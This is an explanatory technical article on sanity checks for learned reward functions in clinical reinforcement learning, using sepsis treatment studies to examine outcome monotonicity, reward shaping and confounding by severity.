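# Sanity checks for learned reward functions in clinical reinforcement learning

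## Learned rewards in clinical decision-making and why they are checked

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for making sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, chooses an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its choices to maximize the total reward. Researchers have applied it to hospital records for treatments that doctors adjust repeatedly, such as fluids in sepsis, ventilator settings and sedation. The resulting rule recommends a treatment for each patient at each moment.

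The rule's recommendations depend on the reward, but a hospital record contains only data such as blood pressures, doses, laboratory results and a date of discharge or death. *Reward the Reward Designer* (Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup) argues that reward engineering is the bottleneck for clinical reinforcement learning because medicine, unlike games, has no built-in score. Many researchers have written the reward by hand. Others now fit it to data or have a language model produce it. This makes mistakes harder to spot, because a reader can check a hand-written formula directly but can learn almost nothing from the weights of a fitted network. A sanity check is a quick test of the reward itself that a researcher runs before trusting a policy trained on it.

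### One patient in four-hour steps

A hypothetical 68-year-old woman arrives in intensive care with sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Her mean arterial pressure is 58 mmHg and her blood lactate, which tends to rise when tissues lack oxygen, is 4 mmol/l. Apart from antibiotics, the doctor's main treatments are intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure.

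Sepsis studies commonly divide such a stay into four-hour steps. At each step, the *state* is the list of numbers that describe her. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) use 48 numbers, including vital signs, laboratory values, age and the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, from 0 to 24, where higher means worse organ failure). The *action* is the treatment over the next four hours, which they code as one of five fluid levels and one of five vasopressor levels, giving 25 combinations. If the doctor gives 500 ml of fluid and runs norepinephrine at 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or 12 micrograms per kilogram over the step, the action is fluid level 3 (213 to 520 ml) and vasopressor level 2 (7.2 to 17.4 micrograms per kilogram). The top fluid level covers everything above 520 ml,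 so 600 ml and three litres are coded the same.

The *reward* $r_t$ is a number attached to each state and treatment. Her whole sequence of states and treatments is a *trajectory* $\tau$, and the sum of its rewards is the *return*:

$$G(\tau)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r_t$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. Tan and colleagues train their policies with $\gamma = 0.99$ on records of at most 72 hours, or 18 steps, so a reward at the 18th step still counts for about 84 per cent of its value.

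A *policy* assigns a treatment, or probabilities of treatments, to each state. The clinicians' actual practice is a policy too, called the *behaviour policy* because it produced the data. A *value estimate*, or Q-value, is the return one predicts from here on if the patient receives treatment $a$ now and a stated policy $\pi$ decides everything afterwards:

$$Q_\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r+\gamma V_\pi(s')\,\big]$$

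where $s'$ is the next state and $V_\pi(s')$ is the average of the Q-values there under $\pi$.

Researchers cannot let a partly trained program experiment with doses on septic patients, so clinical work relies on *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the program learns only from recorded data. These data don't include the results of treatments that clinicians did not give. The program has to extrapolate to estimate the value of such a treatment, and a procedure that always picks the highest estimate will tend to pick treatments whose value is overestimated. A reward function fitted to the same records has the same weakness.

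A widely used hand-written reward adds a fixed amount at the last step if the patient survives, subtracts the same amount if the patient dies, and is zero at every other step. This is hard to dispute as a statement of the aim, but it gives only one number for up to 18 decisions, and it scores a survivor who walks home the same as one on permanent dialysis. These two problems motivate most of the work on learned rewards.

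### Where a learned reward comes from

*Inverse reinforcement learning* runs the usual problem backwards: given what clinicians did, find a reward under which those actions look like good choices. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, started from 8,860 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They wrote the components of the reward by hand (stable vital signs, time on the ventilator, readiness for removal of the breathing tube) and left the seven weights to the data. Their first method adjusts the weights until the resulting policy reproduces the clinicians' average behaviour. It did not converge, which they put down to features that vary with the length of stay. They then turned to a Bayesian method, which assumes that a clinician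 in state $s$ chooses treatment $a$ with probability

$$\Pr(a\mid s,R)=\frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a',R)}}$$

Here $Q^*$ is the value estimate under the best policy for a candidate reward $R$, and $\alpha$ sets how reliably clinicians are assumed to pick the best treatment. The method gives more weight to candidate rewards that make the recorded choices more probable. In the fitted reward, physiological stability has a larger weight than oxygenation.

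This method treats clinicians' habits as evidence of their aims. If a whole unit sedates too heavily, the learned reward will favour heavy sedation. Yu and colleagues also excluded admissions that did not end in successful discharge, so their data contained no deaths for the learned reward to penalise.

To collect *preferences between trajectories*, researchers ask assessors which of two patients' courses went better. The assessors don't have to treat patients perfectly or assign scores. Researchers then fit a reward function whose returns rank the pairs the same way. The method needs many pairs, and clinicians' time is expensive.

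A more direct approach is to derive the reward from a *fitted mortality model*. Let $p(s)$ be the predicted probability that a patient in state $s$ will die, and let the reward at each step be the fall in that risk, $r_t=p(s_t)-p(s_{t+1})$. This gives feedback every four hours. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel and the return is the initial risk minus the final risk, $p(s_0)-p(s_T)$, so the reward is useful only if the model is right about the last state. Such models are also subject to *confounding by severity*. Sicker patients receive more treatment and die more often, so a model with doses among its inputs can easily attribute the deaths to the drugs.

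Finally, a language model can write the reward as program code. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) lists foundation models as a source of rewards alongside human demonstrations and preferences, and cites work in which language models either design the function or supply the feedback for fitting one. A clinician can read the code, but it has not been fitted to or tested on data. For example, a line that adds reward whenever mean arterial pressure exceeds 65 mmHg looks plausible at a glance, but it rewards the use of vasopressors to keep the pressure up whether or not the patient is recovering.

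### How one such reward is built

Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR), which Tan and colleagues published in April 2026, takes its preferences from text that hospitals already hold. The data are 25,370 intensive-care stays with sepsis from MIMIC-IV, the successor database, each paired with the discharge summary that a doctor wrote at the end of the hospital stay. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads the narrative parts of the summary below a short header with dialysis status, initial SOFA score and length of stay. It then assigns a trajectory quality score $y$ from 1 to 5:

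- 1: death after an abrupt collapse, possibly with something that better care could have changed
- 2: death after a prolonged or largely irreversible decline
- 3: survival with a very poor result, such as new dependence on dialysis or discharge to a hospice
- 4: survival with partial recovery and significant remaining illness
- 5: survival with good recovery

The model also returns a relevance score $\eta$ between 0 and 1 for how informative the summary is about sepsis management. It gave a quality score of 4 and a relevance score of 0.82 for a patient whom doctors quickly weaned off norepinephrine and who went home with two coronary stents and chronic heart failure.

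The scores then become preferences. Trajectory $\tau_i$ beats $\tau_j$ whenever $y_i>y_j$, and the *Bradley-Terry model*, a standard model of paired comparisons, turns returns into the probability of that result:

$$P_\theta(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)}}{e^{R_\theta(\tau_i)}+e^{R_\theta(\tau_j)}},\qquad R_\theta(\tau)=\sum_{t} r_\theta(s_t,a_t)$$

The probability depends only on the difference between the two returns. Equal returns give one half, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. The network $r_\theta$ takes the 48 state variables plus eight learned numbers for each of the two dose levels, passes them through a small two-layer perceptron, and outputs one reward per step. Nobody labels individual steps, so fitting has to spread a judgement about the whole stay over them.

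An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would minimise $\log(1+e^{-(R_\theta(\tau_i)-R_\theta(\tau_j))})$ averaged over pairs. Tan and colleagues add a weight, a margin and a penalty on large rewards:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{(i,j)}\Big[w_{ij}\log\big(1+e^{\,m_{ij}-(R_\theta(\tau_i)-R_\theta(\tau_j))}\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_\theta(s,a)^2\big]$$

$$w_{ij}=(y_i-y_j)\,\eta_i\eta_j,\qquad m_{ij}=m_0+\alpha\,(y_i-y_j)$$

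(This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the Bayesian method above.) A pair with scores 5 and 2 and relevances 0.9 and 0.8 gets weight $3\times0.72=2.16$. A pair with scores 5 and 4 and relevances of 0.5 each gets 0.25, so the first counts for nearly nine times as much. The required margin between the two returns is larger when the scores are further apart. After fitting, Tan and colleagues clip and squash the per-step rewards into the range from −1 to 1. They train the policy with an offline algorithm that keeps value estimates low for treatments that are rare in the data. They report that the learned reward rises with the quality score.

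Several features of this construction could cause problems that the loss would not reveal. The summary covers the whole hospital stay, while the trajectory covers at most 72 hours around the diagnosis, so a complication in the second week changes the score of decisions made on the first day. The pairing rule, as Tan and colleagues describe it, constrains the difference in score and the number of pairs but not the patients' initial severity. A pair may well consist of a mildly ill patient who recovered and a very ill one who died, and the network can satisfy that preference by giving low reward to severe states, regardless of treatment. The prompt also scores an expected death at 2 and an abrupt one at 1, and counts metastatic cancer and frailty among the signs of an expected death, so some pairs train the network to give higher reward to patients who were already frail.

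### Why the data do not fix one reward

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit a data source equally well, even in the limit of infinite data. Whether this ambiguity matters depends on how the reward will be used. It is harmless for someone who only wants the policy if every reward that fits leads to the same best policy.

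Two changes to a reward are harmless in this sense. One is *positive scaling*, multiplication of every reward by the same positive constant. The other is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced as a safe way to give a learner extra hints. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called the potential, and set

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

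The reason it works is a cancellation, set out in *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) (an MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal name for the arrangement of states, actions and rewards). Each step subtracts the potential that the previous step added, which leaves

$$G'(\tau)=G(\tau)+\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The patient's starting state $s_0$ does not depend on the policy, so if the term $\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)$ vanishes, every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. The best policy therefore does not change, however patients respond to treatment. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without further assumptions about the process, any change to the reward other than scaling or shaping may lead to a worse policy.

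The conditions are easy to break. The shaping term must use the same $\gamma$ as the return, and the potential must stay fixed and may depend on the state but not on the treatment. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) restates the classical guarantee for a fixed potential and examines when it still holds under features of current training systems such as reward normalisation. The squashing step in CN-PR is neither a scaling nor a shaping, so the theorem does not apply to it.

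The end of the trajectory needs the most care. With an infinite horizon, $\gamma<1$ and a bounded potential, the last term goes to zero. Hospital records end, so the potential must be zero in every terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that no later step subtracts the final potential, so it stays in the return as a bias. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that finite episodes, which are extremely common in practice, can end in states with any potential, and this can change the optimal policy.

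A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Let the true reward be +1 for survival and −1 for death, with $\gamma=1$, and let the potential be −0.2 times the SOFA score. A patient starts at SOFA 10. Treatment A gives 80 per cent survival and an average final SOFA of 4, while treatment B gives 90 per cent survival and an average final SOFA of 8. The true expected returns are 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, so B is better. With the final potential left in, the shaped returns are 1.8 for A and 1.2 for B, so the policy prescribes A despite its lower survival. With the final potential set to zero, the returns are 2.6 and 2.8, and the policy prescribes B. In real data, the last recorded step is often not the end of the stay. A quarter of the stays in the CN-PR cohort lasted more than 123 hours, so a 72-hour window cannot cover them.

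Shaping can also change how patients compare with one another, because the shift $-\Phi(s_0)$ is the same for all treatments of one patient but differs between patients. Under the potential above, a patient who arrives at SOFA 10 gains 2 points of return and one who arrives at SOFA 2 gains 0.4. Value estimates also shift, by $-\Phi(s)$, which preserves the ranking of treatments within a state but can change the ranking of patients. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, among trajectories that share a starting state, scaling and shaping are equivalent to multiplying the return by a positive constant and adding another constant. Two rewards with the same best policy can therefore rank the same two patients differently, and a check that compares returns across patients can reject a reward whose policy would have been fine.

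Harmful ambiguity in a learned reward lies mostly in combinations of state and treatment that clinicians rarely produced. Two rewards can agree on every recorded step but differ greatly on giving the highest vasopressor level to a patient with normal blood pressure. More records of the same kind will not distinguish them, so someone has to compute both rewards for that case and compare the values.

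### Eight checks from autonomous driving

Systematic checking of reward functions comes from research on self-driving cars. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) proposed eight sanity checks that examine a reward function independently of the algorithm that will maximise it. They tried the checks on 19 publications, ten of them in detail. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks is flawed, while one that fails any of the last four needs a closer look.

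| Check | Sign of trouble | Failure means | Use on a learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe reward shaping | Reward for a way of behaving instead of a result | Flaw | Indirect: vary the treatment and watch the reward |
| 2. Preference ordering | Higher return for a trajectory that people agree is worse | Flaw | Direct, on pairs not used in fitting |
| 3. Indifference points | More tolerance of risk than people accept | Flaw | Direct |
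| 4. Learnable loopholes | A trained policy repeats bad behaviour that earns reward | Flaw | Difficult with offline data |
| 5. Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no place in the reward | Warning | Compare the labels with the inputs |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Warning | Weak: fitting spreads the weight |
| 7. Trial-and-error design | Someone tuned the reward until the policy looked good | Warning | Extends to prompts, scoring scales and constants |
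| 8. Incomplete description | No full account of reward, discount, time step or ending | Warning | Direct |

Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 of the 19 publications used reward shaping, such as rewarding the car for staying near the centre of its lane, and found two more arguable. Eight of the 13 were among the ten they studied closely, and none of those eight separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe. For the preference check, they compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway with a car that never leaves its parking space. Of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven gave the car that crashed a higher return. Researchers described their design process for eight of the publications, and they had used trial and error in all eight.

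Knox and colleagues meant their checks for hand-written rewards, but they suggest that the checks could also partly evaluate learned ones, which they see no apparent way to judge without already knowing the true measure of performance. The preference ordering and indifference point checks need only a return for a given trajectory, so they work on a network as they do on a formula. The pairs used should be ones the reward was not trained on. CN-PR is fit to preferences, so running the preference check on its training pairs would measure only that fit.

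Shaping is harder to find in a network because the network has no separate shaping term, but one can check whether the treatment is an input to the reward. In CN-PR it is, so the reward can depend directly on the dose. No potential can account for that direct dependence, since potentials depend only on the state. One can test the reward by holding the patient's state fixed, changing the dose, and seeing whether the reward changes in a direction that a clinician would defend.

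In CN-PR, the check for missing attributes shows that the language model is prompted to weigh antibiotics and control of the source of infection, but neither is among the 48 state variables or the 25 actions. If early antibiotics saved a patient, the fitted reward can only attribute the survival to something else that was happening at the time, perhaps the fluids. Redundant inputs are less of a problem in a fitted network than in a formula with fixed weights, but they complicate other tests. SOFA is calculated partly from creatinine, bilirubin and platelets, which are also inputs, so a test that changes creatinine but not SOFA may describe a patient who cannot exist. On the eighth check, Tan and colleagues state the discount factor and the time step and print their full prompt, but give no values for $m_0$, $\alpha$, $\lambda$ or the constant in the squashing function.

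The check for loopholes loses the most usefulness when applied to medicine. In driving, a researcher runs the trained policy in a simulator and watches what it does. Knox and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the researcher takes a trajectory with the bad behaviour, removes that behaviour with as little change as possible, and compares the two returns. With a recorded patient, the researcher can't continue the edited trajectory past the first changed dose, because nobody knows what the patient's blood pressure would have been four hours later.

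The eight checks also don't test how large the reward can become on an input unlike anything in the training data. This omission matters more for networks than for hand-written rewards, whose range can usually be worked out from the formula. A fitted network can return almost any number for a patient unlike those in its training data, and training a policy to maximise the return favours actions that lead to states where that number is high.

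## Do better patient outcomes receive higher total reward?

Of the eight driving checks, preference ordering needs the least adaptation for medicine, because patients' outcomes supply the preferences. Few people dispute that surviving is better than dying, or that going home is better than moving to a hospice. A reward has *outcome monotonicity* if trajectories with better outcomes receive higher returns. This check is easy to run because it requires only recorded trajectories, not a trained policy.

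The procedure starts with patients whose records played no part in fitting the reward. For each of them, the researcher computes the return using the reward in its final form (after any clipping or squashing) and the discount factor that the policy will use. The remaining step is to measure how well the order of the returns matches the order of the outcomes. When the outcome is survival or death, a natural measure is the probability that a randomly chosen survivor outscores a randomly chosen patient who died, known as the AUC (area under the curve):

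$$\mathrm{AUC}=\Pr(G_{\text{surv}}>G_{\text{died}})+\tfrac12\Pr(G_{\text{surv}}=G_{\text{died}})$$

An uninformative reward scores 0.5 and a perfect ordering scores 1. For outcomes with more than two levels, the usual choice is Spearman's correlation $\rho$, which ranges from −1 to 1. It is the ordinary correlation computed on ranks, with tied patients sharing their average rank. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant changes neither measure.

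### CN-PR's labels and CN-PR's outcomes

Tan and colleagues first compare the CN-PR reward with the quality scores that a language model assigned to the discharge summaries. On the test patients, the mean reward per trajectory has a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the quality score. Between patients who scored 5 and those who scored 1, Cohen's d (the difference in mean reward divided by the standard deviation) is 3.41 (95 per cent confidence interval 3.03 to 3.82). If both groups' rewards were normally distributed with equal spread, a patient from the top group would have a higher reward than one from the bottom group about 99 per cent of the time. However, this is an easy contrast between people who recovered well and people who died abruptly, and most of the cohort scored 4 or 5.

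Those two results show that the reward reproduces its training labels on new patients. They can't show that the labels were any good, and for that one needs outcomes that did not go into them. Tan and colleagues also correlate the cumulative reward with six other quantities:

- days alive and free of vasopressors, ventilation and dialysis in the first week
- hours until shock resolves, meaning 12 hours in a row without vasopressors and with a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg
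- death in hospital
- average fluid level per step
- average vasopressor level per step
- a discharge score from 0 (death or hospice) to 7 (home)

They do the same for three hand-written rewards. The first rewards only survival. The second combines SOFA and lactate with a final reward for survival. The third subtracts the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2), a bedside score of abnormal vital signs, at each step.

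| Quantity | CN-PR | CN-PR without relevance weights | Mortality only | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 | CN-PR with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support-free days | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| Hours to shock resolution | −0.22 | −0.19 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Death | −0.57 | −0.55 | −0.64 | −0.63 | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Fluid level | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
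| Vasopressor level | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Discharge score | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.02 |

CN-PR has the strongest correlation in every row except death, but few of these quantities are independent of how the reward was made. Scores 1 and 2 are reserved for patients who died, and the scoring prompt specifies how the language model should interpret each discharge destination, so death and discharge are close to training labels. Time to shock resolution depends on vasopressors and blood pressure, both inputs to the reward network. The two dose rows are averages of the treatment levels that the network takes as inputs, and they measure treatment rather than outcome. A correlation of −0.30 with vasopressor level could mean that the network gives low reward to very sick patients, or only that it penalizes vasopressor use.

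The mortality-only reward gives a baseline for the discharge score. Patients who died get a discharge score of 0, so a reward based only on survival already reaches 0.41. CN-PR's higher 0.59 suggests that it also orders the survivors to some extent by how well they recovered. A stricter test would use an outcome that occurred after the doctor wrote the summary, such as death or readmission in the next 90 days.

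The last column is a *negative control*, a deliberately uninformative reward that a sound check should reject. Tan and colleagues shuffled the quality scores among the patients and fitted the reward again. The correlations nearly vanish, with a maximum of 0.12, so the fitting procedure does not produce a strong association by itself. But they shuffled only once, and a network fitted to noise is still a function of the patient's state, so it may correlate with severity by luck. Refitting on, say, 20 different shuffles would show how large such accidental correlations get.

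The shuffle also breaks the link between the labels and how sick the patients were on arrival, so a reward that had learned only to give sicker patients low reward would pass this control easily. Shuffling the scores only among patients with similar initial severity would be more informative, because the refitted reward could still learn severity and CN-PR would have to outperform it.

### How high the correlation can go

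A correlation of −0.57 with death looks moderate, but Spearman's correlation with a two-valued outcome cannot reach 1 when the returns are all different. Suppose a share $p$ of patients die and every survivor outscores everyone who died. Rescale the ranks of the returns to run from 0 to 1, which gives them a variance of 1/12. The patients who died occupy the bottom of the ranking, with an average rank of $p/2$, and the survivors average $(1+p)/2$, so the gap is one half. The covariance between rank and survival is $p(1-p)$ times that gap, and the variance of the survival indicator is $p(1-p)$. Hence

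$$\rho_{\max}=\frac{\tfrac12\,p(1-p)}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/12}}=\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

With an imperfect ordering the gap is $\mathrm{AUC}-\tfrac12$, which gives a conversion between the two measures:

$$|\rho|=|2\,\mathrm{AUC}-1|\,\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

The Spearman correlation between total reward and mortality can reach a magnitude of at most 0.87 when half the patients die, and only 0.38 when 5 per cent do. In the CN-PR cohort, 3,877 of 25,370 patients (15.3 per cent) died, so the maximum is 0.62. CN-PR's correlation of −0.57 is close to that limit in magnitude and corresponds to an AUC of about 0.96.

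The mortality-only reward's correlation of −0.64 exceeds the ceiling in magnitude, probably because of ties. If groups of patients with shares $q_k$ have identical returns, the variance of the ranks shrinks and the ceiling rises to $\sqrt{3p(1-p)/(1-\sum_k q_k^3)}$. An undiscounted mortality-only return has two values, and its correlation with death would be exactly −1. With discounting, the return also depends on the number of steps, but all survivors with a full 72-hour record still tie. A single tied group of 37 per cent of the patients would raise the ceiling to 0.64. The other possible explanation is a higher death rate among the patients scored. The rate would have to be 16.3 per cent, about two standard errors above the cohort's rate if the patients scored were a random fifth of the cohort.

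Either way, the mortality-only reward includes the outcome itself, so its correlation of −0.64 is probably about the best any reward could do here, and CN-PR's is 89 per cent as strong. That seems very high for a network whose inputs cover at most 72 hours of a stay that may last weeks. Tan and colleagues state that the comparison with quality scores uses test patients, but they say only that the outcome correlations come from the internal dataset. If that includes training patients, some of the agreement may be due to overfitting.

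The ceiling also matters for comparisons between hospitals. Tan and colleagues retrained the reward on a reduced set of variables and applied it without further fitting to 4,404 patients from AmsterdamUMCdb, a Dutch intensive-care database. The correlation with death was −0.69, apparently better than in Boston, but 21.9 per cent of the Dutch patients died, which raises the untied ceiling to 0.72. The mortality-only reward reached −0.76. CN-PR's correlation was 91 per cent of that reward's in Amsterdam and 89 per cent in Boston, so CN-PR transferred well but did not really improve.

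If an outcome has several levels with shares $q_k$ and no returns are tied, the highest possible rank correlation is $\sqrt{1-\sum_k q_k^3}$. If the five quality scores had shares of 5, 10, 10, 40 and 35 per cent (made-up figures), it would be 0.94. CN-PR's correlation of 0.63 with its own labels therefore leaves much more room for improvement than its −0.57 with death. With the same shares, a reward that separated deaths from survivors perfectly but ordered patients at random within each group would have a correlation of about 0.41 with the quality scores.

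### Choosing among rewards by correlation

Researchers can also use outcome monotonicity to select a reward. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, have a language model choose the important measurements for a disease and then write 20 candidate reward functions as program code. They apply the method, called medR, to sepsis, mechanical ventilation and dialysis. Each candidate has the form

$$R=\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1},t+1)-\Phi(s_t,t)-\lambda C(a_t)$$

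The potential $\Phi$ is higher when the chosen measurements are recent and close to healthy values, and it shrinks as the stay goes on. $C$ is a cost that rises with the dose. To pick a candidate, Xu and colleagues compute three correlations between each trajectory's total reward $R_\tau$ and a reference quantity:

$$J_{\text{surv}}=\rho(R_\tau,\,Y_\tau),\qquad Y_\tau=\mathbf 1(\text{survival})+\frac1T\sum_t\mathbf 1\big(|\text{SOFA}_t-\text{SOFA}_{\text{baseline}}|<2\big)$$

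$$J_{\text{conf}}=-\rho(R_\tau,\,U_\tau),\qquad U_\tau=\text{average time since each measurement}$$

$$J_{\text{comp}}=\rho(R_\tau,\,E_\tau),\qquad E_t=H(s_{t+1})-H(s_t)-0.1\,\bar a_t$$

Here $H$ is an average score between 0 and 1 for how normal the measurements are, and $\bar a_t$ is the dose size. They call the three measures survival, confidence and competence, and choose the candidate closest to the ideal point from those that no other candidate beats on all three. They split the patients into separate groups for fitting and testing the policy and for developing and testing the reward, which is good practice.

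The text says the survival measure's SOFA term checks for an increase over baseline, but the printed formula uses the absolute difference, so patients also lose credit for improving. A survivor whose SOFA stays at 10 throughout gets the full score of 2, while one who improves from 10 to 4 in the first hours gets little more than 1. A reward function could therefore score higher on $J_{\text{surv}}$ by giving more reward to the patient who did not improve.

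Xu and colleagues report how the three correlations change when they remove part of the method. Each cell lists the correlations for survival, confidence and competence, in that order.

| Version | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full medR | 0.68, 0.57, 0.69 | 0.69, 0.82, 0.61 | 0.60, 0.66, 0.60 |
| Without feature selection | 0.61, 0.47, 0.55 | 0.65, 0.77, 0.55 | 0.50, 0.46, 0.42 |
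| Without the potential | 0.44, 0.50, 0.65 | 0.41, 0.24, 0.49 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.48 |
| Without the three-part structure | 0.56, 0.54, 0.56 | 0.60, 0.74, 0.59 | 0.52, 0.70, 0.58 |

(The paper's text gives a survival correlation of 0.40, not 0.50, for dialysis without feature selection.) For sepsis and ventilation, removing the potential worsens the survival measure the most, while for dialysis, feature selection matters more.

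As a baseline, GPT-5 wrote a sepsis reward in one attempt, without the prescribed structure. This reward scored 0.73 on survival, higher than medR's 0.68, but only 0.50 on competence, against medR's 0.69. Anyone who selected rewards by their correlation with survival alone would have picked the GPT-5 reward. Xu and colleagues conclude that it encourages inefficient or unsafe amounts of treatment in pursuit of survival. They may be right, but all three correlations come from what clinicians did, so a low competence score does not show how a policy trained on the reward would behave.

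The competence comparison also favours medR by construction. The sum of $E_t$ over a stay is the final health score minus the initial one, minus a penalty for doses. A medR return has the same form, with a different health score and some discounting. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that rewards containing survival will naturally do well on $J_{\text{surv}}$. The same logic applies to medR on $J_{\text{comp}}$.

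How much of a medR return reflects recovery is another matter. Summing the rewards leaves

$$G(\tau)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T,T)-\Phi(s_0,0)-\lambda\sum_t\gamma^tC(a_t)$$

The final potential, which is a bias in ordinary shaping, is the only term here that rewards improvement. In Xu and colleagues' example sepsis reward, the potential lies between 0 and 1 and halves every 48 hours, $\gamma$ is 0.99 per hourly step, and each dose level of each drug subtracts 0.0625 per hour. A complete recovery at hour 72 can therefore add at most 0.17, while the lowest fluid level subtracts 0.19 over the first three hours and 3.2 over all 72. This reward ranks heavily treated patients mostly by dose. It could still correlate well with survival, since sicker patients receive higher doses.

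### A reward trained without mortality

*Smart Imitator* (Perera, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the circularity of training on deaths and then checking against deaths. It starts with rules that flag poor treatment decisions. One rule flags a sepsis treatment if, by the next step, the SOFA score has risen, lactate has risen to at least 4 mmol/l, and mean blood pressure is below 70 or above 80 mmHg. It learns a bad policy from the flagged decisions and a good policy from the unflagged ones, then mixes the two equally to get a mediocre one. It applies all three to the same recorded patient states and fits a reward whose totals rank the good policy first, the mediocre one second and the bad one last.

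As a check, Perera and colleagues plot average rewards from admission to discharge for patients who survived and patients who died. Survivors receive higher rewards, although the method never used mortality. Perera and colleagues do not report an AUC or a correlation, so it is hard to tell how much the two groups' rewards overlap.

This is better evidence than agreement with a training label, but it is still limited. SOFA, lactate and blood pressure are strong signs of how sick someone is. The fit also cannot determine any term in the reward that depends only on the state. When the good and bad policies are applied to the same patient, the states are identical and only the treatments differ, so adding such a term changes both totals equally. But the term can raise or lower the average reward of survivors relative to patients who died, because the two groups pass through different states.

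### Long and short stays

The length of the record alone can make total reward correlate with outcome. In the CN-PR cohort, the median intensive-care stay was 58.4 hours for survivors and 97.1 hours for patients who died. Perera and colleagues, who used an earlier release of the same database, report 92.3 and 158.5 hours. Within CN-PR's 72-hour limit, the median survivor would have about 15 steps and the median patient who died would have 18. A reward of −1 for every step, whatever the patient's state or treatment, would therefore tend to give survivors a higher total. It would pass this check despite containing no information about treatment, while an equally uninformative reward of +1 per step would fail.

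In the Amsterdam data, the median stay was 103.9 hours for survivors and 94.9 hours for patients who died. Most patients in both groups stayed longer than 72 hours, so a constant penalty per step should barely distinguish them. CN-PR's strong correlation with death in these data is therefore some evidence that it does more than count steps.

When a reward consists only of penalties, a long stay that ends in survival can receive a lower total than a short one that ends in death. The NEWS2 reward subtracts the score divided by 20 at every step except the last, where death gives −1 and survival gives 0. A patient with a constant score of 4 who survives a stay of 18 steps gets $-17\times0.2=-3.4$. A patient with a constant score of 10 who dies at the fifth step gets a higher total, $-4\times0.5-1=-3.0$. This may partly explain why the NEWS2 reward has the weakest correlation with death of the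 three hand-written rewards, even though its formula includes death.

Taking the mean instead of the sum removes the direct effect of length but creates other errors. Consider three made-up patients:

| Patient | Rewards | Sum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick recovery | 6 steps at 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.40 |
| Slow recovery | 9 steps at −0.4, then 9 at 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.10 |
| Late collapse and death | 16 steps at 0.5, then 2 at −1 | 6.0 | 0.33 |

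Summed reward is highest for the patient who died. Mean reward is correctly highest for the quick recovery, but it is still higher for the death than for the slow recovery, because two terrible steps barely lower an average over 18. Tan and colleagues use mean rewards when comparing with quality scores, and cumulative rewards when correlating with outcomes. The discounted sum matters most because it is what a policy maximises. Repeating the check among patients with equally long records shows how much of the result depends on length.

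### A reward that passes and raises mortality

The most serious way to pass wrongly is through confounding by severity, and it does not require a strange reward or a mistake in the calculation. Suppose that 2,000 patients, half of them mildly ill and half severely ill, received either a low or a high dose of some drug:

| Patients | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 mild | 900 patients, 90 deaths (10%) | 100 patients, 5 deaths (5%) |
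| 1,000 severe | 100 patients, 50 deaths (50%) | 900 patients, 360 deaths (40%) |
| All 2,000 | 1,000 patients, 140 deaths (14%) | 1,000 patients, 365 deaths (36.5%) |

The high dose is associated with lower mortality in both groups. But doctors mostly gave it to the severely ill, so in the combined data it is associated with much higher mortality. A reward that gives 0 for a low dose and −1 for a high dose, and ignores everything else, has an average return of −0.42 among survivors and −0.72 among patients who died. The AUC is 0.65 and the correlation with survival is 0.26, so the reward passes the check. A shuffled-label control would not detect the problem either, because the association between dose and death in the data is real.

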